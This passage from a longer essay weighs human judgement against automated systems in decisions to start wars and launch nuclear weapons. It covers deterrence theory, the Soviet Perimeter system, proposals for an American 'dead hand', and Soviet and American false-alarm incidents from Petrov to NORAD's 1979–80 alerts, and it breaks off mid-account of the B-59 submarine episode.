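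A machine probably would not have given Putin a better forecast. Many American officials, who had no reason to flatter him, also expected Kyiv to fall within days, because they overrated the Russian army and underrated Ukraine's will to fight. Software that compared the two sides' troops, tanks and aircraft would probably have made the same error. Putin could not have frightened the software as he could Naryshkin, which might have been an advantage. But he could have replaced or ignored it, and his engineers would have had the same reasons as his spies to give him the answer he wanted.

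### Intuition without practice

In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* (September 2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, attack one possible argument for human control, that experienced leaders sense things no calculation includes. They find that people who trust human intuition over AI mean one of three things by "intuition".

Metaphysical intuition is access to truth through God or the soul. Hill and Gerras reject it as a basis for policy because no test could disprove it. Evolutionary intuition is gut feeling shaped by natural selection. It is quick and often useful, but it is suited to a world very different from the modern one, and it leads people to think the earth is flat. A machine cannot evolve as we did, but Hill and Gerras do not think it needs to. They cite John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who wrote the hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, for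 the view that AI should be judged by how well it serves human goals, not by whether it works as a person does.

They take expert intuition more seriously. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters match a fire to ones they remember, think of a response that worked before and check whether it fits, all within moments. The best are very good at it. But when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, the formulas did as well or better. Kahneman explains the difference by arguing that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn from, the expert practises repeatedly, and feedback is quick and clear.

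War seldom meets these conditions. Circumstances change, the results of a decision are slow or hard to see, and a commander who makes a bad mistake may not survive to learn from it. Training helps, but it differs from war. Hill and Gerras mainly discuss the conduct of war, but their argument is even stronger for the decision to start one. A firefighter may attend hundreds of fires, but a president may decide on a major war only once or twice in a career and leave office before the results are clear, and no living leader has ordered a nuclear strike.

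The same shortage affects machines. Formulas of Meehl's kind are fitted to many past cases with known outcomes, and Lebow's older list has only 94 wars in more than three and a half centuries, most of them fought by states unlike any that exist now. Hill and Gerras answer that recent AI can learn from very few examples and can survive its mistakes. A machine can fight a million simulated wars, but it then learns how war works in the simulation, whose designers had the same 94 cases to go on. Language models have also often escalated in simulated crises. Hill and Gerras treat the superiority of human judgement as a theory to test and say AI developers should try to beat human judgement, but they do not claim that it is inferior. They add that even if human judgement keeps an edge in some settings, combining people with AI to find and strike targets will almost certainly cancel that edge.

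### The imaginary human

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons unfairly compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and fear, and does what he intends. No soldier meets this standard, because people are biased, tired and frightened, especially in combat. Heller thinks machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than people ever have. In reply to those who, like Wilson, value the compassion that machines lack, he argues that the benefits of compassion in combat are far smaller than the harm done by emotions such as stress and anger.

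Heller writes mostly about how soldiers fight, but his demand for realistic comparisons also applies to the decision to go to war, where machines should be compared with actual leaders, including angry and badly informed ones. His prediction that machines will obey the law better than soldiers do is harder to extend to that decision. An army can test thousands of times on a firing range whether a weapon tells tanks from buses, using answers that everyone accepts. Nobody has an agreed list of justified wars to test a machine against, and lawyers disagree even about when an attack is imminent. Heller's demand also applies to his own argument. Machines that obey the law better than soldiers are only predicted, and comparing them with real people is no fairer than comparing real machines with ideal people.

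Two of Heller's other points favour caution about automation. He says autonomous weapons do not decide whom to kill, because they follow targeting rules that people gave them. By the same reasoning, a system that started a war would be carrying out somebody's earlier judgement about when force is warranted, and that person may have had all the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon list. Heller also thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make it easier for democracies to go to war, since fewer of their own soldiers die. He adds that fewer civilian deaths would have the same effect. In Fearon's terms, when war is less destructive, there are fewer settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. But Heller points out that most weapons developed in the past century have also made war easier to choose, so he sees this as an objection to modern warfare in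 general.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a US Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and told him that he did not need to know. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. The Air Force eventually discharged him. Ron Rosenbaum tells the story in *How the End Begins* (2011).

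The launch procedure included no check on the president's state of mind, so it could not resolve Hering's question. Codes only show a crew that an order is authentic, and the rule that two officers must act together only prevents one deranged officer from launching alone. The Air Force had a serious reason for this arrangement, since a threat to retaliate is less convincing if every crew first investigates whether the president is well. But it meant that the crews were there to carry out the decision, and the Air Force removed Hering because he wanted to judge it. A machine in his place would have launched more reliably, but it would not have reduced the risk of an irrational president giving the order.

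## Irrational threats and automatic retaliation in nuclear deterrence

The Air Force removed Major Hering for reasons of deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh its gains. Deterrence suggests a third view of human judgement, in which irrationality can be useful. An enemy may never attack if it expects a furious leader or an unfeeling machine to strike back whatever the consequences.

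### The credibility problem

Suppose one country has destroyed another's cities with nuclear weapons. The victim's president has survived and still has missiles on submarines. She had threatened to retaliate in order to prevent this attack, and the threat failed. Firing now would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, bring back none of her own citizens, and perhaps provoke a second strike on the survivors. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that retaliating at this point would not be rational even as a matter of self-interest.

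She might still fire to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or simply for revenge, in which case firing would not be self-defeating. But an enemy who thinks her humane or prudent can predict that she will hold back, and may attack for that reason. The credibility problem is that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and the enemy may doubt that a sensible person would carry it out.

Nuclear threats are even harder to believe when a state makes them over something less than its own survival. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reviews a long dispute among political scientists about such threats. Two sceptics, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states with anything beyond self-defence, because threats to use them for conquest are so hard to believe.

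### How likely retaliation has to be

A threat of retaliation can deter an attack even if the retaliation is not certain. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker gains 10 if there is no retaliation and loses 100 if there is. If the chance of retaliation is p, the attacker's average result is 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 10 − 110p. The attacker therefore loses on average once p exceeds 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

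A president who would probably refuse to retaliate can therefore still deter an attack. If the attacker thinks there is a one in five chance that she will fire, it expects to lose 12 by attacking. Replacing her with a machine that always fires would raise the expected loss to 100, but the attacker already had reason not to attack. In this example, a state can keep its deterrent without giving up the possibility of human refusal.

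The result depends on the numbers, and deterrence can fail in at least three ways. One is a surprise attack that kills the leaders. Suppose the president would retaliate half the time, but the attack has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone with authority to order a response. The chance of retaliation falls to 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.1), and the attacker now gains 4.5 on average.

The threshold also rises with the attacker's potential gain. If a successful attack is worth 200 instead of 10, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 200/300, about 67 per cent, so a president who might well refuse to retaliate no longer deters the attack.

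Finally, the attacker may misjudge the chance of retaliation. Its decision depends only on its own estimate, so if the true chance is 30 per cent but the attacker thinks the president is a coward and puts it at 5 per cent, it will attack. Overconfidence of the kind Johnson and McDermott found in their war game would encourage this mistake. For the same reason, a president who would never fire can still deter an enemy who thinks she might.

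Certain retaliation by a machine could help in all three cases, provided the enemy knew about the machine and believed it would work.

### Burning bridges and doomsday machines

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by giving up the power to choose, a tactic he called commitment. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that sees the fire knows the army will have to fight and may leave it alone.

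Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, applied the idea to the game of chicken in *On Escalation* (1965). Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Kahn suggested that a skilful player might arrive drunk, wear dark glasses and throw the steering wheel out of the window. He also recognised that the trick fails if the other driver is not looking, and that if both drivers try it they crash.

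Few leaders can commit themselves to nuclear war so completely. Schelling's alternative was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A president may be unable to convince anyone that she would choose mutual destruction over the loss of an ally's city. But she can send troops to the city and put her bombers on alert, and then an accident, a panic or a disobedient officer might start a war regardless of what she wants.

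Suppose the confrontation carries a 5 per cent chance of a war in which each side would lose 100. The expected loss is 5, so a rival that values the city at only 4 should give way, even though neither government would choose the war. But the president runs the same risk, so the threat makes sense for her only if she values the city at more than 5. Human error is useful here only because it makes war more likely, so it is odd to call it a safeguard.

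In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn took commitment to its limit by imagining a ten-billion-dollar device, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on earth. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. His doomsday machine met most of these criteria, but nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill too many people too automatically. He meant it as a warning against judging a deterrent only by how well it deters. In the example above, the machine would raise the chance of retaliation from 20 per cent, which was already adequate, to 100 per cent, but one mistake would then kill everybody.

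### Can it be rational to carry out the threat?

Philosophers have argued about whether it could be rational for the president in the bunker to fire. Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a terrible attack only if it really intends to retaliate against innocent people. Bluffing would not work, perhaps because the enemy has good spies. Kavka argued that forming the intention could be right, because it would probably save many lives, although acting on it would be wrong. David Lewis states the same paradox in *Devil's Bargains*, but adds that the intention might be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky. Kenny rejects this combination. Gerald Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* describes this camp as holding that if using the weapons is impermissible, so is intending to use them.

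Kavka also saw a practical difficulty, because people cannot simply decide to intend something they know they will have every reason not to do. He illustrated this in 1983 with a puzzle in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. You would be paid before it was time to drink, so you would then have no reason to swallow something that would make you ill for a day. Because you would know this at midnight, you could hardly form the intention. A good and rational president has the same trouble intending to retaliate. Kavka concluded that she would have to corrupt herself by becoming someone who would fire.

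David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh sets out Gauthier's argument that intending to retaliate is rational if it gives you the best expected result, and that acting on a rational intention is also rational.

In a hypothetical case, a country that makes no threat faces a 50 per cent chance of an attack that would inflict a loss of 100. A sincere threat to retaliate reduces the chance to 2 per cent, but if the country is attacked and retaliates, its total loss is 150. The threat therefore cuts the expected loss from 50 to 3. On Gauthier's view, a president who adopted the policy for this reason has already taken the loss from retaliating into account, and should not reconsider if the attack comes. On Kavka's view she should reconsider, because after the attack she can only choose between losing 100 and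 losing 150.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier notes that he sometimes departs significantly from his earlier paper. In a later article, MacIntosh explains that the 1984 theory counted both keeping promises to cooperate and carrying out threats to retaliate as rational, whereas the 1994 theory covered only the promises. The two differ because someone who keeps a promise after being helped is usually still better off than if she had never made it, while a president who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never threatened. She loses 150, instead of the 100 she would have lost if she had been attacked without making the threat.

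If Kavka and the later Gauthier are right, a clear-headed president would not retaliate, and an enemy who knew she was clear-headed could attack. A machine can fire without forming an intention, so it seems to solve the problem without corrupting anybody, but the president still has to switch it on and leave it on. If she can switch it off after the enemy attacks, the enemy may expect her to, and the credibility problem returns, but if she can't, nobody can stop the machine when it is wrong.

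### The madman theory

Leaders have also tried to appear irrational without a machine. H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in *The Ends of Power* (1978) that Nixon described his "Madman Theory" to him during the 1968 election campaign. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, and armed bombers flew patrols over the Arctic. Historians generally think he hoped to frighten Moscow into pressuring North Vietnam. No breakthrough followed, and the United States did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973.

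One failure does not refute the theory, especially as Nixon was only pretending and the Soviet leaders may have guessed. The political scientist Roseanne McManus has studied leaders whom others really did consider mad. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), she distinguishes leaders who calculate normally but have extreme goals from those who seem not to calculate at all, and madness about one issue from madness about everything. Using the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argues that a leader gains most from appearing to have extreme goals on a single issue. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), a statistical study, she found that a reputation for madness makes it harder to deter challenges. It sometimes also hurts a leader once a crisis has begun, though it may help under certain conditions.

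A likely reason is that deterrence requires a promise as well as a threat. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes you will not shoot if they stop. In the earlier example, a one in five chance of retaliation gave the attacker an expected loss of 12. Suppose the attacker also fears that a mad leader will strike it unprovoked, in which case it would lose 100, and suppose it can prevent this by attacking first. If it puts the chance of an unprovoked strike above 12 per cent, it expects to lose more by waiting than by attacking, so the leader's reputation for madness causes the war it was supposed to prevent.

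A leader who is fanatical about one border but otherwise rational gives rivals an obvious way to stay safe, which is not crossing it. A machine that always retaliated and never fired otherwise could do this even better. But if the machine was prone to false alarms, rivals would have to treat it like a leader who might attack for no reason.

### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic deterrent. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from retired officers and designers, who disagree about how much the system could do without human input.

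Blair (1993) based his description of the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In November 1984 a Soviet missile relayed a launch order to a second missile, which was fired 40 minutes after the first. American intelligence tracked both, but the launches looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the full system would work in four steps.

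1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the Soviet military high command, sends a radio bunker near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the bunker monitors its link to the General Staff and looks for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and the equipment detects explosions, it composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets take off and spend about 30 minutes broadcasting the order to nuclear missiles, which fire without any action by their crews.

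Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, gives people a larger role. His *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes Perimeter as a way of communicating orders within a longer procedure. In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically transmit a launch order. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command, probably after a conference call that included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This command also allowed a reserve post to order a launch, but only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's command post were gone. Podvig says it is unknown how much discretion the post's operators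 had.

Some Soviet officials wanted to go further and make retaliation fully automatic. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal to do this had received too little attention. Leaders would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig concludes from such documents that the idea lacked support and that the Soviet system never worked this way, so somebody would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

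Former Soviet officials gave a Pentagon contractor conflicting accounts of automatic triggers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Danilevich said the Soviets had studied such triggers but stopped work on them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that an automatic trigger had entered service, to be activated only in a crisis. Podvig's version seems more likely, because Belyakov is unlikely to have complained about neglect in 1985 if the Soviet Union already had what he wanted. This does not settle what Russia may have built since.

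If a person did make the final decision, it is unclear what they would have decided. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) described an officer alone in a bunker, with evidence all around him that his country had been destroyed and a checklist he had learned to follow. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* puts three officers in the bunker. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, whether he would have launched, and Yarynich said he could not say.

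An officer as uncertain as Yarynich could still have deterred the United States if the Americans had known about him, but they did not. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that even George Shultz, the secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, had never heard of it. The Soviets were like Kahn's driver throwing away the steering wheel when the other driver could not see him do it. Thompson suggested that they hid the system because they kept almost everything secret and because the Americans might have found a way to disable it. But he also thought that Perimeter existed mainly to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar showed incoming missiles, they might have had about ten minutes to respond before they died. Knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed, they could wait to find out whether the warning was real.

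This is the best argument for automatic retaliation, because it could prevent a war caused by a false alarm. It fits Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, which let leaders wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch, and even then choose not to respond. But the procedure also relied on protected silos and several backup command posts, so Perimeter was only part of what made waiting possible. Thompson gave no example of a leader who had waited because of Perimeter.

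The United States dealt with the same problem by relying on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This kept a human decision in the process but required trusting more people with the weapons.

### A dead hand for America

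In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might now need an automatic system of its own. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and land-based missiles take about 30 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president six minutes or less to respond.

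They considered three other responses. The United States could build forces that could survive a first strike and then retaliate, attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, or place its own fast weapons near its rivals to push them towards arms control. Their fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct it.

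*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were somewhat more cautious. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as software learns the board game Go. They also wrote that they cared less about which option the government chose than about the shrinking time for decisions.

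O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. Other critics, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz review, warn that an automated launch system could malfunction, that an enemy could hack it, that nobody has enough real data on nuclear war to train it properly, and that it could act too fast for anyone to catch a mistake.

The proposal is also riskier than Perimeter, which by most accounts would have acted only after nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership had fallen silent. Lowther and McGiffin's system would automate launch under attack, firing nuclear weapons on its own assessment that an attack was under way, before the incoming weapons arrived. Thompson defended Perimeter on the grounds that it gave people time to learn that a warning was false, and a system that fires on warning would remove that time.

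Lowther and McGiffin are right that a strike on the leadership could undermine deterrence, but their first option deals with that danger. If enough weapons and commanders survive an attack, a president does not need to respond in six minutes, and the attacker still has to expect retaliation. The United States already keeps missiles on submarines at sea for this purpose. The remaining weakness is getting orders to the submarines, which is a reason to improve communications and backup command before automating the decision.

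### Are automated threats more convincing?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the claim that machines make nuclear threats more believable. Their draft, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), appeared the year before the published article. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, asking people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. He keeps control of the launch in one version, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

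| Study | Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| October 2024 | 117 members of parliament | About 39 per cent in both versions | Support about 9 points lower with automation |

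In the first study, participants read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The later two studies dropped that wording because a real system might allow someone to override it. In the first two studies, each participant read only one version of the threat. The members of parliament in the third study read both, in random order, because there were so few of them. Having each person read both versions makes it easier to detect a difference between them, but it also lets participants see what the researchers are comparing.

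The politicians thought nuclear use was equally likely in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It also measures survey answers rather than decisions in a crisis, and it removes the doubt a real government would have about whether Putin had handed over control.

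In the first study, automation also raised members of the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, without any NATO attack, by more than 13 percentage points. That fear could push a government to back down, as Schelling's threats do, but it could also weaken the assurance that backing down will keep the country safe.

In the scenario, the automated threat protects an invader from the countries trying to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz consider this a reason to prepare for such threats and say that their findings do not mean states should adopt automated systems. Their experiment did not test threats to retaliate for a nuclear attack on a state's own territory, which is the case that both Perimeter and the proposal by Lowther and McGiffin address. Such threats are already much easier to believe, so automation can add less credibility.

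## What people did when warning systems were wrong

A system that fires automatically on warning gives nobody the chance to notice that the warning is false. The safety a state gives up by using one depends on what people have done when warning systems were wrong. The best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whom many writers credit with preventing a nuclear war in 1983.

### Petrov's alarm

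On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites that monitored the United States for missile launches. The satellites had officially entered service only nine months earlier. A computer determined whether they had detected a launch, and Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), notes that the designers were particularly proud of this automation.

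Shortly after midnight the computer reported a launch. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong, but they saw no missiles in the picture from the satellites. Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) adds that radar operators had not detected any. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. A military commission later found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult light.

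Petrov did not know at the time that he was right. In a newspaper article in the National Security Archive's collection, he recalls feeling as if he were sitting "on a hot frying pan", and says nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack. Hackaday quotes him as saying he realised only 23 minutes later that nothing had happened.

He described a funny feeling in his gut, but he could also give reasons. Relations with Washington were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before, but he still thought an attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely. He did not believe that the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellites were new and that false alarms happened. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) calls his decision "a guess and gut instinct", which understates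 his reasoning. He combined the missing picture with background knowledge that was not built into the program, and concluded that a false alarm was the most likely explanation.

None of this was irrational in any of the four senses, except perhaps that he broke a rule. He even relied partly on the Americans being rational, because an attack with five missiles would have left most of the Soviet arsenal free to retaliate. That was a good bet, but it could have been wrong, because an attacker might fire a few missiles first to kill the leadership or blind the radars.

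Accounts differ on whether Petrov broke a rule. According to the Arms Control Association, Petrov later said that he defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig thinks the computer had already sent the alarm up the whole chain of command automatically. If so, Petrov could not have held it back, and he added his assessment to an alarm his superiors already had.

The accounts also differ on what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* calls a Soviet counter-strike the natural response and credits his decision with preventing it. Kania says that an officer who simply trusted the system might have caused a worldwide nuclear war. Podvig disagrees. He says in his Russian Nuclear Forces Project article that the alarm had to pass three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General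 Staff, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Even if none had, he argues, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command that made a launch order possible, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Podvig's argument is strong on what the Soviet Union planned, but less strong on what frightened leaders might have done. He accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning alone, and most of his evidence about Soviet alarms comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Still, for the popular version of the story to be true, several layers of officers and then the leadership would have had to believe an alarm that the radars did not support, and abandon a procedure designed to spare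 them that decision. Petrov probably reduced the risk of war, perhaps only slightly, but his report alone is unlikely to have prevented one.

If Podvig is right, the Soviet decision to wait for explosions before firing protected the world more than the officer on duty did. An officer in Petrov's position matters more in a state that might fire before anything has landed. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig does not think this proves that Russia now plans to launch on warning, but he says such a change would make false alarms more dangerous.

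The same procedure makes the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 less alarming than its reputation suggests. On 25 January a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway. Norway had given notice, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials merely showed Yeltsin how the device worked the day after the launch. No account describes him issuing the preliminary command, and nobody appears to have refused to do anything, so the case provides little evidence about human judgement either way.

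### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Declassified documents describe the American alarms in much more detail. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, collected data from all the satellites and radars that watched for a Soviet attack. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These three posts also received some data directly from the sensors. When something looked like a launch, duty officers at all four posts held a conference call, which could escalate through three levels. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the calls made over eighteen months.

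| Type of call | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

The 147 possible threats averaged about two a week. None was an attack, and the duty officers handled almost all of them without involving anyone more senior.

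One of the four threat assessments came on 3 October 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket falling out of orbit. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, was on the call. He found the experience "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) says that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call that brought in the national security adviser, the defence secretary and the country's most senior general. The officers considered this but did not do it at once.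 Their delay broke the rules, but it was reasonable because only one radar had reported the missile.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, test software somehow put a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's live displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that operators had never seen a false warning like it. The displays showed the kind of attack they expected, an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, so Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack would not have helped them.

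It helped that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). He wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and that those on the threat assessment call judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then the military had begun to react. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not on board.

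Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had raised their level of alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs. A later National Security Archive publication reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president about his own department, so his account may make the response seem more orderly than it was.

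A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. By Hart and Goldwater's account, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected no launches. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of an attack.

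All four command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. This was ordinary, sound reasoning, and much of it did not require a person. Afterwards NORAD added software to check that its messages matched the data behind them. SAC required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data before alerting the crews.

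Yet it took 33 minutes to end the alert. Podvig reconstructed the night minute by minute for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) and could not find a good explanation for the delay. NORAD had declared everything clear by 2.28, but at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer moved the call up to a threat assessment. Hart and Goldwater say that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedures, the higher-level call also set off preparations for war, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

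Three days later NORAD tried to reproduce the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD formally reported within four minutes that there was no attack, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had caused the error, people had corrected it, and the country had not been close to nuclear war. They thought SAC had been prudent to start its bombers' engines, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape and crews can switch the engines off again. But Podvig's article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see sensor data showing no attack, yet they kept working through checklists because a screen showed random numbers, and no checklist let them say that they did not trust the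 screen.

Both conclusions have some support. Nobody took an irreversible step, but the procedures took the response to the false alarms further than the officers' own beliefs would have. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had come during a crisis or Soviet missile tests.

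In one story from this period, a senior official believed the alarm. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but waited for confirmation before telling the president. Odom then called to say that the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called a third time and said that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 when it published the documents, but Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project article links the 3 a.m. call to the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at about 2.26 a.m. If Gates's second-hand account is accurate, Brzezinski did well to wait, but he changed his mind because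 of the other warning systems.

### Refusing an order

Officers sometimes have to doubt an order rather than a warning. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig, relying on Yarynich, a former officer who worked on Perimeter, reports that about thirty centres received the order, and that officers at all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not carry it out.

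This is better evidence of willingness to disobey than Petrov's case, because the rules required obedience and the refusals had an effect. The refusals were also based on sound judgement. But one centre did put its unit on alert. If officers responded to a false launch order in the same way, 29 refusals out of 30 would still leave one unit firing its missiles. That is unlikely, since a launch order needs codes and would face more scrutiny, but it shows why letting any one person start an attack is different from letting any one person stop it.

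The most famous case of one person stopping another happened aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the submarine to make it surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. It had lost contact with Moscow, and the crew were suffering from heat and bad air. In the usual version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of using it.

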